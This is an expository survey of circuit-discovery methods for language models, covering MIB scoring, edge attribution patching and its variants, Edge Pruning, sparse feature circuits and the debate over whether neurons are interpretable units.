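*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) compares different kinds of circuit by converting them all to edges. Including a node counts as including all its outgoing edges, and including one of the d numbers in its output vector counts as including 1/d of those edges. This puts node-based methods at a disadvantage. In GPT-2 small, a first-layer head has 409 outgoing edges, about 1.3% of the graph's edges, so a circuit containing just that head counts as larger than an edge-based circuit with 400 edges.

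Another way to measure a circuit's size is to count its nonzero weights. An edge between two neurons is one virtual weight, but an edge from one head to another's query input in GPT-2 small is a 64 × 64 matrix, or 4,096 numbers. Unlike an edge count, a weight count reflects this difference. Counting weights is mainly useful for networks trained to have few nonzero weights, since almost no weights in an ordinary network are exactly zero.

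### How MIB scores a method over many sizes

A search method usually ranks edges, and the researcher then picks a cutoff. To keep the cutoff from deciding the comparison, Mueller and colleagues score the whole ranking:

1. Take circuits with at most 0.1%, 0.2%, 0.5%, 1%, 2%, 5%, 10%, 20%, 50% and 100% of the edges.
2. Measure the faithfulness f of each, using the logit difference and replacing everything outside the circuit with activations from a fixed corrupted prompt.
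3. Plot f against the proportion of edges, k, and compute two areas:

   CPR = ∫ f(k) dk

   CMD = ∫ |1 − f(k)| dk

The integrated circuit performance ratio (CPR) is higher for methods that find components that help with the task. The integrated circuit-model distance (CMD) is lower for methods whose circuits behave like the full model. When a circuit outperforms the full model, CPR improves but CMD worsens, so CMD is the better choice for explaining what the model does.

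*Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) objects that CMD can give a method a worse score for correctly giving a high rank to a component that works against the answer. The high rank puts that component in the small circuits, where it lowers faithfulness. The objection is fair for small circuits, but larger ones need the same component to match the model.

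Vaidyanathan and colleagues point out a bigger problem, which is that both areas give little weight to small circuits. Seven of the ten sizes are at most 10% of the edges, but that range covers only a tenth of the axis, while the range from 50% to 100% covers half. Suppose one method reaches a faithfulness of 1 with 0.1% of the edges, and another stays at 0 until it has 10%. The second needs 100 times as many edges, but its CMD is only about 0.07 worse. Random rankings have a CMD of about 0.75 on IOI in GPT-2 small. To give small circuits more weight, Vaidyanathan and colleagues propose measuring the area on a logarithmic size axis.

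MIB's scores also depend on whether the search and the test use the same ablation. Mueller and colleagues ran one gradient-based method on IOI in GPT-2 small with three kinds of replacement value. The method's CMD was 0.03 when the search used corrupted activations, as MIB's test does, but 0.29 when it used means and 0.30 when it used optimal constants.

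## Using gradients instead of running every patch

Attribution patching estimates the effect of a patch without running it. A backward pass gives the gradient of the output measure with respect to every internal activation. Multiplying this gradient by the difference between the clean and corrupted activations gives the estimate. Neel Nanda proposed the method, and most of the faster circuit searches build on it.

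Let L be the output measure, such as the logit difference, and let e be the activation that one unit sends to another. A first-order Taylor expansion treats L as a straight line near the clean value of e:

L(e corrupted) ≈ L(e clean) + (e corrupted − e clean) · ∂L/∂e

The gradient ∂L/∂e comes from the clean run. The last term is the attribution score, the estimated change in L. The score is exact if L changes linearly between the two values of e, but can be far off otherwise.

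Attribution patching relies on activations as much as real patching does, because it needs them from both prompts and its gradient also depends on them. Both methods miss any unit whose activation is the same on both prompts.

### One backward pass for every edge

In 2023 Syed and colleagues applied the estimate to edges and called the result edge attribution patching (EAP). It works as follows:

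1. Run the model on the corrupted prompt and store each unit's output, o′.
2. Run it on the clean prompt and store each unit's output, o.
3. Run a backward pass from the clean output and store the gradient g at each unit's input.
4. Score the edge from unit u to unit v as

   score(u→v) = (o′ᵤ − oᵤ) · gᵥ

5. Average the scores over many prompt pairs, rank the edges by absolute value and keep the top k.

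One backward pass is enough because v's input is the sum of the outputs of all the units before it. A small increase in any term of a sum increases the sum by the same amount, so every edge into v has the same gradient. GPT-2 small has 157 senders (the embedding, 144 heads and 12 MLPs) and 445 receiving inputs. EAP needs only one vector per token for each of these, 602 in total, to score 32,491 edges.

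If a backward pass takes as much computation as two forward passes, EAP takes the equivalent of about four forward passes per prompt pair, compared with 32,491 for real patching. The dot products in step 4 add roughly a fifth of a forward pass in GPT-2 small. Their number grows in proportion to the number of edges, so in a model with 70 billion parameters and 40 million edges they would add nearly five forward passes, which is still negligible compared with the 40 million that real patching would take.

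EAP can't use the KL divergence from the full model as its measure. In the clean run that divergence is zero, which is its minimum, so every gradient, and therefore every score, is zero. Researchers have to use a task-specific measure such as the logit difference instead.

### How accurate the first estimates were

Syed and colleagues checked EAP against activation patching on the Docstring task, in which a small transformer completes the description of a Python function. EAP's edge scores explained only about a quarter of the variance in the real effects (R² = 0.27). The line of best fit had a slope of 0.53, so EAP typically overestimated effects by a factor of about two.

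To find out why, they gradually moved the activations of the worst outliers from their clean values to their corrupted ones. The output changed quickly at first and then more slowly, so estimating from the slope at the clean end overstated the total change. The other cases they examined all involved edges from the embeddings, and they suspect that a blend of two embeddings is an abnormal input for the model. These figures come from one task in one very small model, so they don't give a general error rate.

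Despite these errors, EAP was good at picking out the edges of circuits that people had already found by hand. Syed and colleagues compared it with ACDC on IOI, Docstring and Greater-Than, a task about comparing years. EAP identified circuit edges better than ACDC on two of the three tasks, and ACDC did better on the third when it used KL divergence. Inaccurate scores can still give a useful ranking if the important edges are near the top. On IOI, only six edges outside the manual circuit had scores beyond ±0.25. But overlap with a manual circuit is a weak test, and EAP looks much worse when tested on faithfulness.

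### Averaging the gradient along a path

A gradient can give the wrong estimate of a patch's effect in the three-input network y = ReLU(2a + b + 3c − 2). The clean input is (1, 1, 0) and the corrupted input is (0, 1, 0), so only a differs, and patching it changes y by −1.

| Where the gradient is measured | Gradient for a | Estimated change in y |
|---|---|---|
| Clean input (a = 1) | 2 | −2 |
| Corrupted input (a = 0) | 0 | 0 |
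| Average from a = 0 to a = 1 | 1 | −1 |

As a falls from 1 to 0.5, y falls twice as fast. At 0.5 the weighted sum reaches the threshold, and y stays at zero as a falls further. The clean gradient reflects only the steep half of the path and the corrupted gradient only the flat half, but averaging the gradient over the whole path gives the right answer.

A zero estimate is the more damaging error for a search because it puts an important edge at the bottom of the ranking. It can also happen at the clean end of the path, whenever the output is flat there but changes further along.

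*When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) proposes a second-order correction to attribution patching. Adding only the next term of the Taylor series would not help in this network, because that term measures curvature and a ReLU is straight on both sides of its threshold. The term is more likely to help in most language models, which use smoother functions that do curve.

Averaging gradients along a path is an older technique called integrated gradients, which researchers developed to measure the importance of a model's inputs. In *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, Hanna and colleagues combined it with EAP to make EAP-IG. They blend the embeddings of the two prompts in m steps, run the model forward and backward on each blend, and average the gradients:

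score(u→v) = (o′ᵤ − oᵤ) · (1/m) Σₖ gᵥ(xₖ), where xₖ = x′ + (k/m)(x − x′)

Here x and x′ are the clean and corrupted embeddings, and k runs from 1 to m. Hanna and colleagues use m = 5. If we treat a as the input in the small network, the five gradients would be 0, 0, 2, 2 and 2, for an estimate of −1.2. The method takes about m times as many gradient computations as EAP, but that count still doesn't depend on the number of edges. It can also use KL divergence, because the gradient is usually nonzero on a blended input.

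More steps don't necessarily bring EAP-IG closer to real patching. Blending the prompts changes every activation at once, whereas a patch changes one. Suppose the corrupted input to the small network is (0, 0, 0), so that a and b both change:

| Method | Effect of a | Effect of b |
|---|---|---|
| Real patch | −1 | −1 |
| Clean gradient | −2 | −1 |
| Average gradient along the path | −2/3 | −1/3 |

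The averaged scores add up to −1, the total change in y. They divide the joint effect between a and b, while each real patch measures the whole effect of removing one of them. In this example, the two estimates have the same total error.

Hanna and colleagues found something similar in GPT-2 small. Across six tasks, EAP-IG's scores had a correlation of more than 0.8 with real patching effects, always higher than EAP's, but its errors were not consistently smaller and it did not rank the edges better overall. Its top 50 or so edges did overlap more than EAP's with the top edges from real patching, and these edges matter most for a small circuit.

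The effect on faithfulness depended on the task:

| Task | Result |
|---|---|
| Subject-verb agreement | EAP's circuits were completely unfaithful below 1,000 edges; EAP-IG's were much better |
| Naming a word's category | EAP-IG with KL was fully faithful at 2,000 edges; EAP was about halfway |
| Naming a capital's country | EAP-IG scored at least 0.2 higher at every size |
| Greater-Than | EAP-IG scored about 0.1 higher at small sizes |
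| Gender bias | Real patching did better than both up to 500 edges |
| IOI | Real patching passed 0.8; both estimates levelled off at 0.6 with the logit difference |

On subject-verb agreement, EAP gave too low a score to an edge the task needs, the one from the embeddings to the first MLP. It also selected many heads without selecting any edge into them. The researchers removed these heads because they receive only corrupted input, and EAP's circuits with 100 and 200 edges then had nothing left.

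On the word-category task, circuits found by EAP-IG with KL did better than circuits built from real patching scores, but Hanna and colleagues warn that EAP-IG may have scored well by leaving out heads that make the right answer less likely.

### Freezing nonlinear terms in the backward pass

Another way to improve the estimate is to change how the backward pass treats the nonlinear parts of the network. Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, replace the ordinary gradient in attribution patching with a coefficient from layer-wise relevance propagation, an older method for dividing a network's output among its inputs. In practice, this means treating some quantities as constants:

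| Part of the network | What the backward pass treats as constant |
|---|---|
| Layer normalisation | The number that the activations are divided by |
| GELU or SiLU (smooth relatives of ReLU) | The factor that multiplies the input |
| A gate that multiplies two activations | Half of the product, which halves the gradient |
| Attention | The attention weights |

GELU, for example, multiplies its input x by a factor Φ(x) that rises from 0 to 1. Its ordinary gradient is Φ(x) + xΦ′(x), and RelP keeps only Φ(x). At x = −1, the ordinary gradient is −0.08, the slope at that point. RelP's coefficient is 0.16, the average slope between −1 and 0. RelP therefore ignores small local bends in the curve, but it is exact only for a patch that sets x to zero. On the small network, RelP gives −2, the same as the clean gradient, because the factor for an active ReLU is 1.

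RelP takes two forward passes and one backward pass, like EAP. To compare it with attribution patching, Rezaei Jafari and colleagues ran both methods and real patching on 100 pairs of IOI prompts in eight models. The table gives the correlation with real patching for five of them, with attribution patching first and RelP second:

| Model | Residual stream | Attention outputs | MLP outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
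| GPT-2 small | 0.75 → 0.97 | 0.98 → 0.96 | 0.20 → 0.99 |
| GPT-2 large | 0.74 → 0.85 | 0.46 → 0.97 | 0.01 → 0.96 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.70 → 0.87 | 0.88 → 0.90 | 0.50 → 0.95 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.39 → 0.77 | 0.94 → 0.96 | 0.91 → 0.95 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.23 → 0.55 | 0.40 → 0.57 | 0.47 → 0.62 |

RelP had the higher correlation in all but one of the 24 comparisons, the one for attention outputs in GPT-2 small. The gains for attention were mostly small, perhaps because the team didn't freeze the attention weights in these experiments. Correlations were lowest in Qwen2-7B, the largest model they tested, so it isn't clear how well RelP works in larger models. A high correlation also doesn't show that the estimates are the right size, since estimates that are all exactly double the true values have a correlation of 1.

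These tests covered only nodes and a single task. Arora and colleagues used RelP to find neuron circuits. They also substituted it for the ordinary gradient in EAP and EAP-IG on Llama 3.1 8B, and concluded that it works well for edges too. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues tested RelP on circuits of SAE features that handle subject-verb agreement in Pythia-70M, and found it about as faithful as integrated gradients with ten steps.

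### Learning which edges to keep

All of these methods score each edge separately, and none measures the effect of removing a particular set of edges. A circuit test ablates thousands of edges together, and their combined effect may be quite different from the sum of their separate effects. In the small network with (0, 0, 0) as the corrupted input, removing a and b together changes y by −1, no more than removing either one alone.

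Edge Pruning, which Bhaskar and colleagues introduced in *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, searches for the whole set at once. It gives each edge a mask value μ between 0 and 1 and mixes the clean and corrupted activations in that proportion:

input to v = Σᵤ [μᵤᵥ oᵤ + (1 − μᵤᵥ) o′ᵤ]

An edge with μ = 1 passes on the sender's output as usual, and an edge with μ = 0 passes on its corrupted output. The model's own weights stay fixed while gradient descent adjusts the masks to reduce

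loss = KL divergence from the full model + a penalty for keeping too many edges

The penalty's target becomes stricter during training, and at the end a cutoff sets each mask to 0 or 1. It was difficult to reach very small circuits with masks on edges alone, so the team added a mask for each node, which can remove all of the node's outgoing edges at once.

Since each unit can now receive a different mixture, the model can't keep one running total in its residual stream. It has to store the outputs of all the earlier units separately, which takes a lot of memory.

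Bhaskar and colleagues compared Edge Pruning with ACDC and EAP on IOI, using GPT-2 small and a single H100 GPU. Each circuit kept about 3.4% of the edges. The table gives the KL divergence from the full model, where lower is better, and the search time:

| Method | 200 prompts | 400 prompts | 100,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | 0.92 (5.2 hours) | 0.88 (11.3 hours) | Not run |
| EAP | 3.47 (21 seconds) | 3.66 (43 seconds) | 3.78 (3.4 hours) |
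| Edge Pruning | 0.25 (46 minutes) | 0.22 (49 minutes) | 0.20 (51 minutes) |

This is the clearest case in which ACDC beats a gradient estimate. Its circuit was much closer to the full model than EAP's, although the search took about 900 times as long. Part of the gap may come from the measure, because Edge Pruning trains on the same KL divergence that the test uses, while EAP can't use it and has to rank edges by a different measure. On Greater-Than, however, EAP did better than ACDC when the circuits had to be very small.

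Edge Pruning takes hardly any longer with more prompts because the team fixed the number of training steps. With 100,000 prompts it was faster than EAP, but EAP did no better with the extra prompts, so it didn't need that many.

The largest test used CodeLlama-13B to evaluate true-or-false expressions such as "((not False) and False) or (False and True)". Edge Pruning found one circuit for prompts with an instruction and another for prompts with three worked examples. Each has less than 0.04% of the model's edges:

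| Type of prompt | Edges in circuit | Model's accuracy | Circuit's accuracy | Same answer as model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction | 1,041 | 82% | 79.25% | 90% |
| Worked examples | 1,464 | 89.25% | 87.25% | 91.25% |

The circuits are nearly as accurate as the model but give a different answer on about one prompt in ten, so they don't fully reproduce its behaviour even on this task. Training used 32 H100 GPUs. The team inspected only a small region of the circuit by hand, since a thousand edges are still hard to interpret. A learned mask can also reach a low loss without correctly representing how the model computes its answer.

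### Paraphrases instead of corrupted prompts

*Beyond Patching* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) presents Spectral Circuit Analysis (SCA), which ranks units without needing a corrupted prompt. SCA looks for what the weight gradients have in common across different wordings of the same prompt. These gradients still depend on activations, because the gradient for a weight matrix is the product of the activations that enter it and the gradients at its output.

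SCA ranks attention heads and MLP weight matrices, 168 units in GPT-2 small, and does not score the edges between them. The procedure has four steps:

1. Write 100 prompts for a task and five paraphrases of each. Compute the weight gradient for every paraphrase and average the five, so that effects of wording tend to cancel.
2. Group the units by layer and by type (attention or MLP). Within each group, apply singular value decomposition to the 100 averaged gradients. This finds the directions along which they vary most, and SCA keeps enough of them to cover 95% of the gradients' total squared size.
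3. Measure the group's consistency. This is 1 if all 100 gradients point the same way and close to 0 if they cancel out.
4. Multiply the consistency by each unit's share of the directions kept in step 2, divided by its number of weights so that large matrices don't win on size alone.

Zhang and colleagues tested the rankings on twelve tasks, including IOI, Greater-Than, subject-verb agreement and recall of facts about people and countries. They replaced the activations of the highest-ranked heads with corrupted ones, which still requires matched prompts, and measured how quickly performance fell. They compared SCA with EAP and two versions of EAP-IG, adding up edge scores to score each head.

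In GPT-2 small, SCA did about as well as the EAP methods on nine tasks. It was worse on the other three, which involve gendered pronouns, price comparisons and people's professions. On those three, SCA needed 20 to 40 heads to remove about 80% of the performance that the EAP-IG versions removed with 5 to 15.

The results were weaker in Pythia-160M. SCA was comparable on six tasks, slower on three, and had a noisy curve on one. No method gave a usable result on the other two tasks, both about comparing numbers, because the clean and corrupted scores were too close.

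On IOI, all of SCA's top ten heads were in the manual circuit, the same result as EAP-IG. Over three repeat runs, the average was 9.3 out of ten. Further down the ranking, SCA missed more of the circuit, especially the duplicate-token heads and the induction heads, which attend to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token. SCA's average precision over the whole ranking was 0.69, compared with 0.86 to 0.89 for the EAP methods and 0.18 for chance.

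The number of paraphrases made little difference. Average precision was 0.68 with two paraphrases and 0.65 with fifteen, so there is only weak evidence that averaging over wordings improves the ranking, at least on IOI.

SCA also still requires much of the manual work. Someone has to specify a wrong answer for tasks that use the logit difference and set rules for the paraphrases. For the gender-bias task, for example, the added wording can't contain words like "he" or "woman".

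A run on GPT-2 small takes 1.5 to 3 minutes on one GPU. It needs about 50 gigabytes of RAM and another 80 for temporary files because it stores a gradient for every weight it analyses. With the same settings, the averaged gradients alone would take about 3 terabytes for 8 billion weights. Zhang and colleagues say larger models will need a modified version of the method.

### How the methods rank on MIB

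The MIB benchmark gives the broadest comparison, although it omits ACDC, Edge Pruning and SCA, and its original results don't include RelP. These are some of the CMD scores that Mueller and colleagues report, where 0 is best:

| Method | IOI, GPT-2 small | IOI, Qwen 2.5 0.5B | Multiple choice, Qwen 2.5 0.5B | Easy science questions, Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP-IG, blending inputs | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.11 |
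| EAP-IG, blending activations | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.30 |
| EAP | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| Learned mask (UGS) | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.20 | Not run |
| Real edge patching | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.36 | Not run |
| Attribution patching of nodes | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.30 | 0.69 |
| Information flow routes | 0.42 | 0.69 | 0.60 | 0.64 |
| Random | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.74 |

The version of EAP-IG that blends activations processes each layer separately, so its number of passes grows with the model's depth. UGS, from Li and Janson, learns a mask over edges, as Edge Pruning does. Information flow routes score an edge by how similar the sender's output is to the receiver's input, and they use no corrupted prompt.

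Mueller and colleagues conclude that EAP-IG with blended inputs does best on average. Its lead over plain EAP on CMD is very small. Across the 11 combinations of model and task, EAP-IG averages 0.068 and EAP averages 0.075, and without IOI in Qwen 2.5, EAP would be slightly ahead on average. The difference is much clearer on CPR, which is higher for circuits that do the task well. EAP-IG had the higher CPR in all 11 cases.

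Real patching came first on one task but did badly on two others, even though EAP and EAP-IG are meant to approximate it. Mueller and colleagues ran it on fewer prompts because it is slow, which may partly explain the poor results. Real patching also tests each edge separately, so even exact scores don't measure the effect of removing many edges at once. A method that approximates it more closely therefore won't necessarily find a better circuit.

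Later entries improved on these scores only slightly. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* describes one team that recalculated EAP-IG scores on resampled prompts and discarded edges whose scores kept changing sign. Its CMD was 0.02 on IOI in GPT-2 small and 0.01 in Qwen 2.5, but 0.45 on multiple-choice questions in Llama 3.1, where ordinary EAP-IG had scored 0.14. Another team started Edge Pruning from EAP-IG's scores. Of the three combinations it tried, its CMD matched that of EAP-IG alone on two (0.03 and 0.02) and was 0.07 instead of 0.08 on the third.

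## Choosing the units: heads, neurons or dictionary features

The MIB comparison used whole heads and MLPs as nodes. Researchers can apply the same gradient estimates to much smaller units, which makes each node more specific but creates many more of them. The options look like this in Llama 3.1 8B:

| Unit | Number | Extra training | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP layer | 32 | None | One node covers 14,336 neurons |
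| Attention head | 1,024 | None | One head may do several jobs |
| MLP neuron | 458,752 | None | Many neurons respond to unrelated things |
| SAE feature, with dictionaries eight times as wide as the stream | About 1 million for the MLP outputs alone | One SAE per location | The dictionary leaves a reconstruction error |

Heads and MLPs are few enough to patch directly. Patching all of them in this model takes 1,056 runs per prompt pair, while patching every neuron would take nearly 459,000, so circuits of neurons or features almost always depend on gradient estimates. But these larger units also mix functions, and the circuits of heads and MLPs that Li and Subramani tested were much less specific to their tasks than circuits of neurons.

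### Sparse feature circuits

Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, used SAE features as nodes. They trained their own SAEs for Pythia-70M and used Gemma Scope for Gemma 2 2B, with separate SAEs for the attention outputs, MLP outputs and residual stream of each layer. Their method has four steps:

1. Run the model on a clean and a corrupted prompt, and use the SAEs to rewrite the activations as features.
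2. Estimate the effect of patching each feature on the output measure.
3. Average the effects over many prompt pairs and keep the features above a threshold.
4. Estimate how strongly the remaining features affect one another, and keep the edges above a second threshold.

The method needs activations both to train the SAEs and to score the nodes and edges. Ordinary attribution patching was accurate for most features but underestimated effects in the first MLP and the early residual stream. The team therefore averaged the gradient over ten points between the corrupted and clean activations.

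### Putting the reconstruction error in the graph

An SAE splits an activation x into two parts:

x = x̂ + ε

Here x̂ is the reconstruction from features and ε is the error. Running the model on x̂ alone can make its predictions much worse. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that inserting one of the best SAEs then available usually made a model's predictions as poor as those of a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the compute. A feature circuit needs SAEs at many places at once, so its predictions could be even worse.

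Marks and colleagues avoid this by keeping ε as an extra node at each location and token position. In the three-input network, suppose an SAE reconstructs the clean value of *a* as 0.8 instead of 1. The weighted sum and the output both fall from 1 to 0.6. Adding the missing 0.2 as an error node restores the output to 1, with the feature contributing 1.6 to the sum and the error 0.4.

The graph now adds up to the original computation, but its error nodes are unexplained. Each one is a whole vector with no label, and it can contain any number of features that the SAE missed. Arora and colleagues also note that a dictionary can split one feature into several, so the nodes depend partly on how large a dictionary the researcher trained.

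Marks and colleagues tested their circuits on subject-verb agreement, using four kinds of sentence such as "The secretaries near the cars", where the verb should be "have" and not "has". They compared feature circuits with neuron circuits from the same search:

| Circuit | Pythia-70M | Gemma 2 2B |
|---|---|---|
| Features and errors that account for most of the performance | About 100 nodes | About 500 nodes |
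| Neurons that account for half of the performance | About 1,500 | About 50,000 |

Ablating a few feature nodes eliminated the model's performance, even with all the error nodes left in place. With neurons, the same effect required ablating hundreds in Pythia and thousands in Gemma.

These counts understate the size of the feature circuits, because an error node counts as one unit even though it contains a whole vector. When the team removed the error nodes in the residual stream, performance dropped severely and stayed low however many features the circuit had. Removing only the attention and MLP errors did less harm. The team also left the first third of the network out of the test, because early features tend to respond to particular words and the test sentences used different words.

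Small feature circuits can still be informative. For sentences that start like "The girl that the teacher sees", the team found features that detect whether the subject is singular or plural, and others that detect the end of the clause between the subject and its verb. One route promotes matching verbs throughout the sentence, and the other carries the subject's number past the clause. But to keep the circuits small enough to label by hand, the team chose ones with 86 nodes in Pythia and 223 in Gemma, each with a faithfulness of only 0.21.

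### Removing a gender cue from a classifier

Marks and colleagues also tested whether their features are useful. They trained classifiers to tell professors from nurses using short biographies. Every professor in the training data was a man and every nurse was a woman, so the classifiers learned to rely heavily on gender.

The team found a circuit for each classifier, read its features and set the ones that seemed irrelevant to profession to zero. They call this method SHIFT. They removed 55 of the 67 features in Pythia's circuit and 43 of the 46 in Gemma's. They then tested the classifiers on equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses. The table gives accuracy at predicting profession, followed by how often the classifier's answer matched the person's gender, where 50% is chance:

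| Classifier | Pythia-70M | Gemma 2 2B |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9%, 87.4% | 67.7%, 81.9% |
| After removing features | 88.5%, 54.0% | 76.0%, 51.5% |
| After removing features and retraining on the same biased data | 93.1%, 52.0% | 95.0%, 52.4% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0%, 49.4% | 95.0%, 50.6% |

Removing random features changed almost nothing. The researchers abandoned a neuron version of SHIFT because they could interpret hardly any of the neurons. They then used the balanced data, which SHIFT doesn't need, to pick the neurons that contributed most to the gender cue. Removing those neurons helped much less in Pythia (75.5%, 73.2%) than removing features had, and it didn't help at all in Gemma (65.1%, 84.3%).

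This is some of the best evidence for dictionary features because it measures a practical result rather than a faithfulness score. However, a method that doesn't use these features also worked. It gives the classifier only a measure of how closely a text matches a list of chosen concepts, and it reached 90.2% on profession in Gemma, well above SHIFT before retraining. SHIFT uses only the list of features in the circuit, so its success provides little evidence about the edges.

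### Feature edges in GPT-2 small

In July 2025, Udell published a negative result about those edges, from a project that applied the same kind of search to GPT-2 small. The search covered five short prompts, including "Copyright (C" and "To be or not to be, that is the", and was meant to find the feature with the largest effect on each prediction. Only two of these features clearly promoted the model's top answer, which was a closing parenthesis in one case and "question" in the other.

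Some of the nodes made sense, but following the edges backwards from those two features did not explain why the model predicted a parenthesis in one case and "question" in the other. Each feature had three strong inputs from earlier in the network. One was a feature for casual exclamations, and the other two had no clear meaning. The exclamation feature and one of the unclear features were the same for both prompts.

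Five prompts is a small sample. Unlike the agreement experiments, the search scored each feature's contribution to the prediction on a single prompt, without a corrupted one for comparison. Features that help with almost any prediction can therefore get high scores, which may be why the same inputs appeared twice.

### Neurons before the output projection

Arora and colleagues argue that earlier comparisons made neurons look worse than they are by measuring them in the wrong place. An MLP in Llama 3.1 computes

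h = SiLU(W_gate x) ⊙ (W_up x)
m = W_down h

where ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. The vector h has 14,336 entries, each the activation of one neuron. The output projection W_down then mixes them into the 4,096 entries of m, which the MLP adds to the residual stream.

Marks and colleagues call any entry of an activation vector a "neuron", even if no nonlinear function comes just before it, so the term includes entries of m and of the residual stream. The nonlinear step in an MLP acts on each entry of h separately, which favors representing useful distinctions in single entries. Nothing comparable applies to m, where each entry is a mixture of all 14,336 entries of h.

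To measure the difference, Arora and colleagues reused the four agreement tasks, with 300 prompt pairs for finding each circuit and 40 for testing it. At similar faithfulness and completeness, circuits made from entries of h were about 100 times smaller than circuits made from entries of m, but still somewhat larger than circuits of SAE features. Switching from averaged gradients to RelP eliminated that size difference, and about 200 neurons gave near-perfect faithfulness and completeness.

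The advantage of h over m was again about 100-fold in Gemma 2 2B, and the pattern was similar in Gemma 2 9B. In the 2B model, using SAEs with 65,000 features instead of 16,000 made little difference to circuit size.

However, the 200 neurons don't fully explain agreement. The search covered only MLP neurons and left the attention heads intact, so it doesn't show how information about the subject reaches the verb.

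Arora and colleagues also found neuron circuits without matched prompts by multiplying each neuron's activation by its gradient, which amounts to comparing the activation with zero. The neuron circuits were again considerably smaller than the alternatives, and RelP again did better than averaged gradients. This method doesn't require a corrupted sentence for every clean one, but someone still has to supply a wrong verb because the score compares it with the right one.

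The top 1,000 neurons have up to 500,000 possible edges per example, and the best method needed about 100,000 of them to reach a faithfulness of 80%. That method counted only direct effects, by blocking gradients through the MLPs in between. Behaviour that depends on a few hundred neurons can evidently still involve far too many connections for a person to read.

### From Dallas to Austin

Arora and colleagues also traced a two-step reasoning task, naming the capital of the state that contains Dallas. An earlier study had used cross-layer transcoders to find separate features for Dallas, Texas and Austin in another model. Arora and colleagues looked for the same steps in the neurons of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct.

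They scored neurons by their contribution to the model's five highest logits and kept those that accounted for at least 0.5% of the total. This left 257 neurons. They then used automatically written descriptions to pick out 23 with particularly meaningful labels, and sorted these into six groups:

| Group | Neurons |
|---|---|
| The idea of a capital | 6 |
| The idea of a state | 6 |
| Dallas | 2 |
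| Texas | 2 |
| Say a capital | 4 |
| Say "Austin" | 3 |

To test the groups, they multiplied the activations in each one by a number between −4 and 4. Every group except "state" could change the model's top answer, and in the expected way. Suppressing the Texas neurons, for example, made the model name the capital of a different state. Changing just one of the "say a capital" neurons could also switch the top answer from the capital to the state in most of a set of 50 questions about capitals.

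These interventions are good evidence that the chosen neurons affect the answer as their labels suggest. They are weaker evidence that the labelled groups make up the whole mechanism, because the researchers left out 234 of the 257 neurons and knew from the earlier study which groups to look for. The researchers acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily, and call for better ways to group and describe them.

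### The argument that neurons are cleaner than they look

Sparse circuits are easier to understand if their neurons have clear roles. In October 2026, Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that most neurons do. Cammarata treats a neuron's positive and negative activations separately. In an audit of Qwen3-32B, roughly 90% of these halves had one main role, about 7% had two related roles, and 2–4% remained unexplained.

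Cammarata proposes that neurons branch out from their original job during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the first and last cases would think they were unrelated. Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis, and warns that the percentages depend on how many weak activations one counts and on what qualifies as one job. Even if "iy" and "do it yourself" belong to one job, a person reading a circuit still needs to know which one the neuron is responding to.

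In a companion paper from Goodfire, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token to a few of its many small MLPs. Removing the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations on each pass raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. Given a short description of a neuron, a second model could distinguish text that activates the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic, and the descriptions work best for strong activations.

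The sparsity result came from one model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) reports a similar test on 23 open models, allowing the same 2.9% rise in loss. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed on each token fell from 37.9% to 21.5% as models got larger, but the number of neurons rose about twentyfold. The test measures the neurons a model needs to predict text in general, and a circuit for one behaviour can be much smaller. Still, the result suggests larger models will not have fewer active neurons to sort through.

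*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, Anthropic, 2026) looks at what neurons add to the residual stream instead of what activates them. A neuron's contribution is its activation multiplied by a fixed vector, its column of W_down. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct adds "John" for prompts on two seemingly unrelated subjects, the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the authorship of the fourth Gospel.

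Shone and Dunlap found that neurons added two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of the cases they sampled. When they moved neurons' outputs to other layers, the outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most of the network. Changing a fact usually required changing many neurons, but those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact. These findings make it easier to label what a neuron sends along its outgoing edges, but they don't explain why the neuron became active, which a circuit should also show.

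Other researchers are unconvinced by the broader claim. According to the news report *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), Chris Potts of Stanford considers Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that people understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's workings. His objection could be right even if most single neurons are easy to label, because it concerns how much of a network people have explained.

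### What still favours dictionaries

The main argument for dictionaries is that people have found their features easier to interpret in direct comparisons. In a study by Marks and colleagues, crowdworkers rated features from Pythia-70M as significantly more interpretable than neurons, though again with the broad definition of "neuron". *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), a new version of a 2024 study of Claude 3 Sonnet, reports a similar result for MLP neurons. In random samples of 50 neurons and 50 features, the neurons were significantly less interpretable and typically responded in several unrelated contexts.

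The same study checked whether the features were just copies of neurons. It compared a random set of residual-stream features with every neuron in the earlier layers, and found almost no resemblance in meaning between a feature and its best-matching neuron. Cammarata's essay reported instead that SAEs mostly found copies of existing neurons, according to a summary in *David Africa's Shortform* (Africa, 2026). The two results come from different models, so both could be true.

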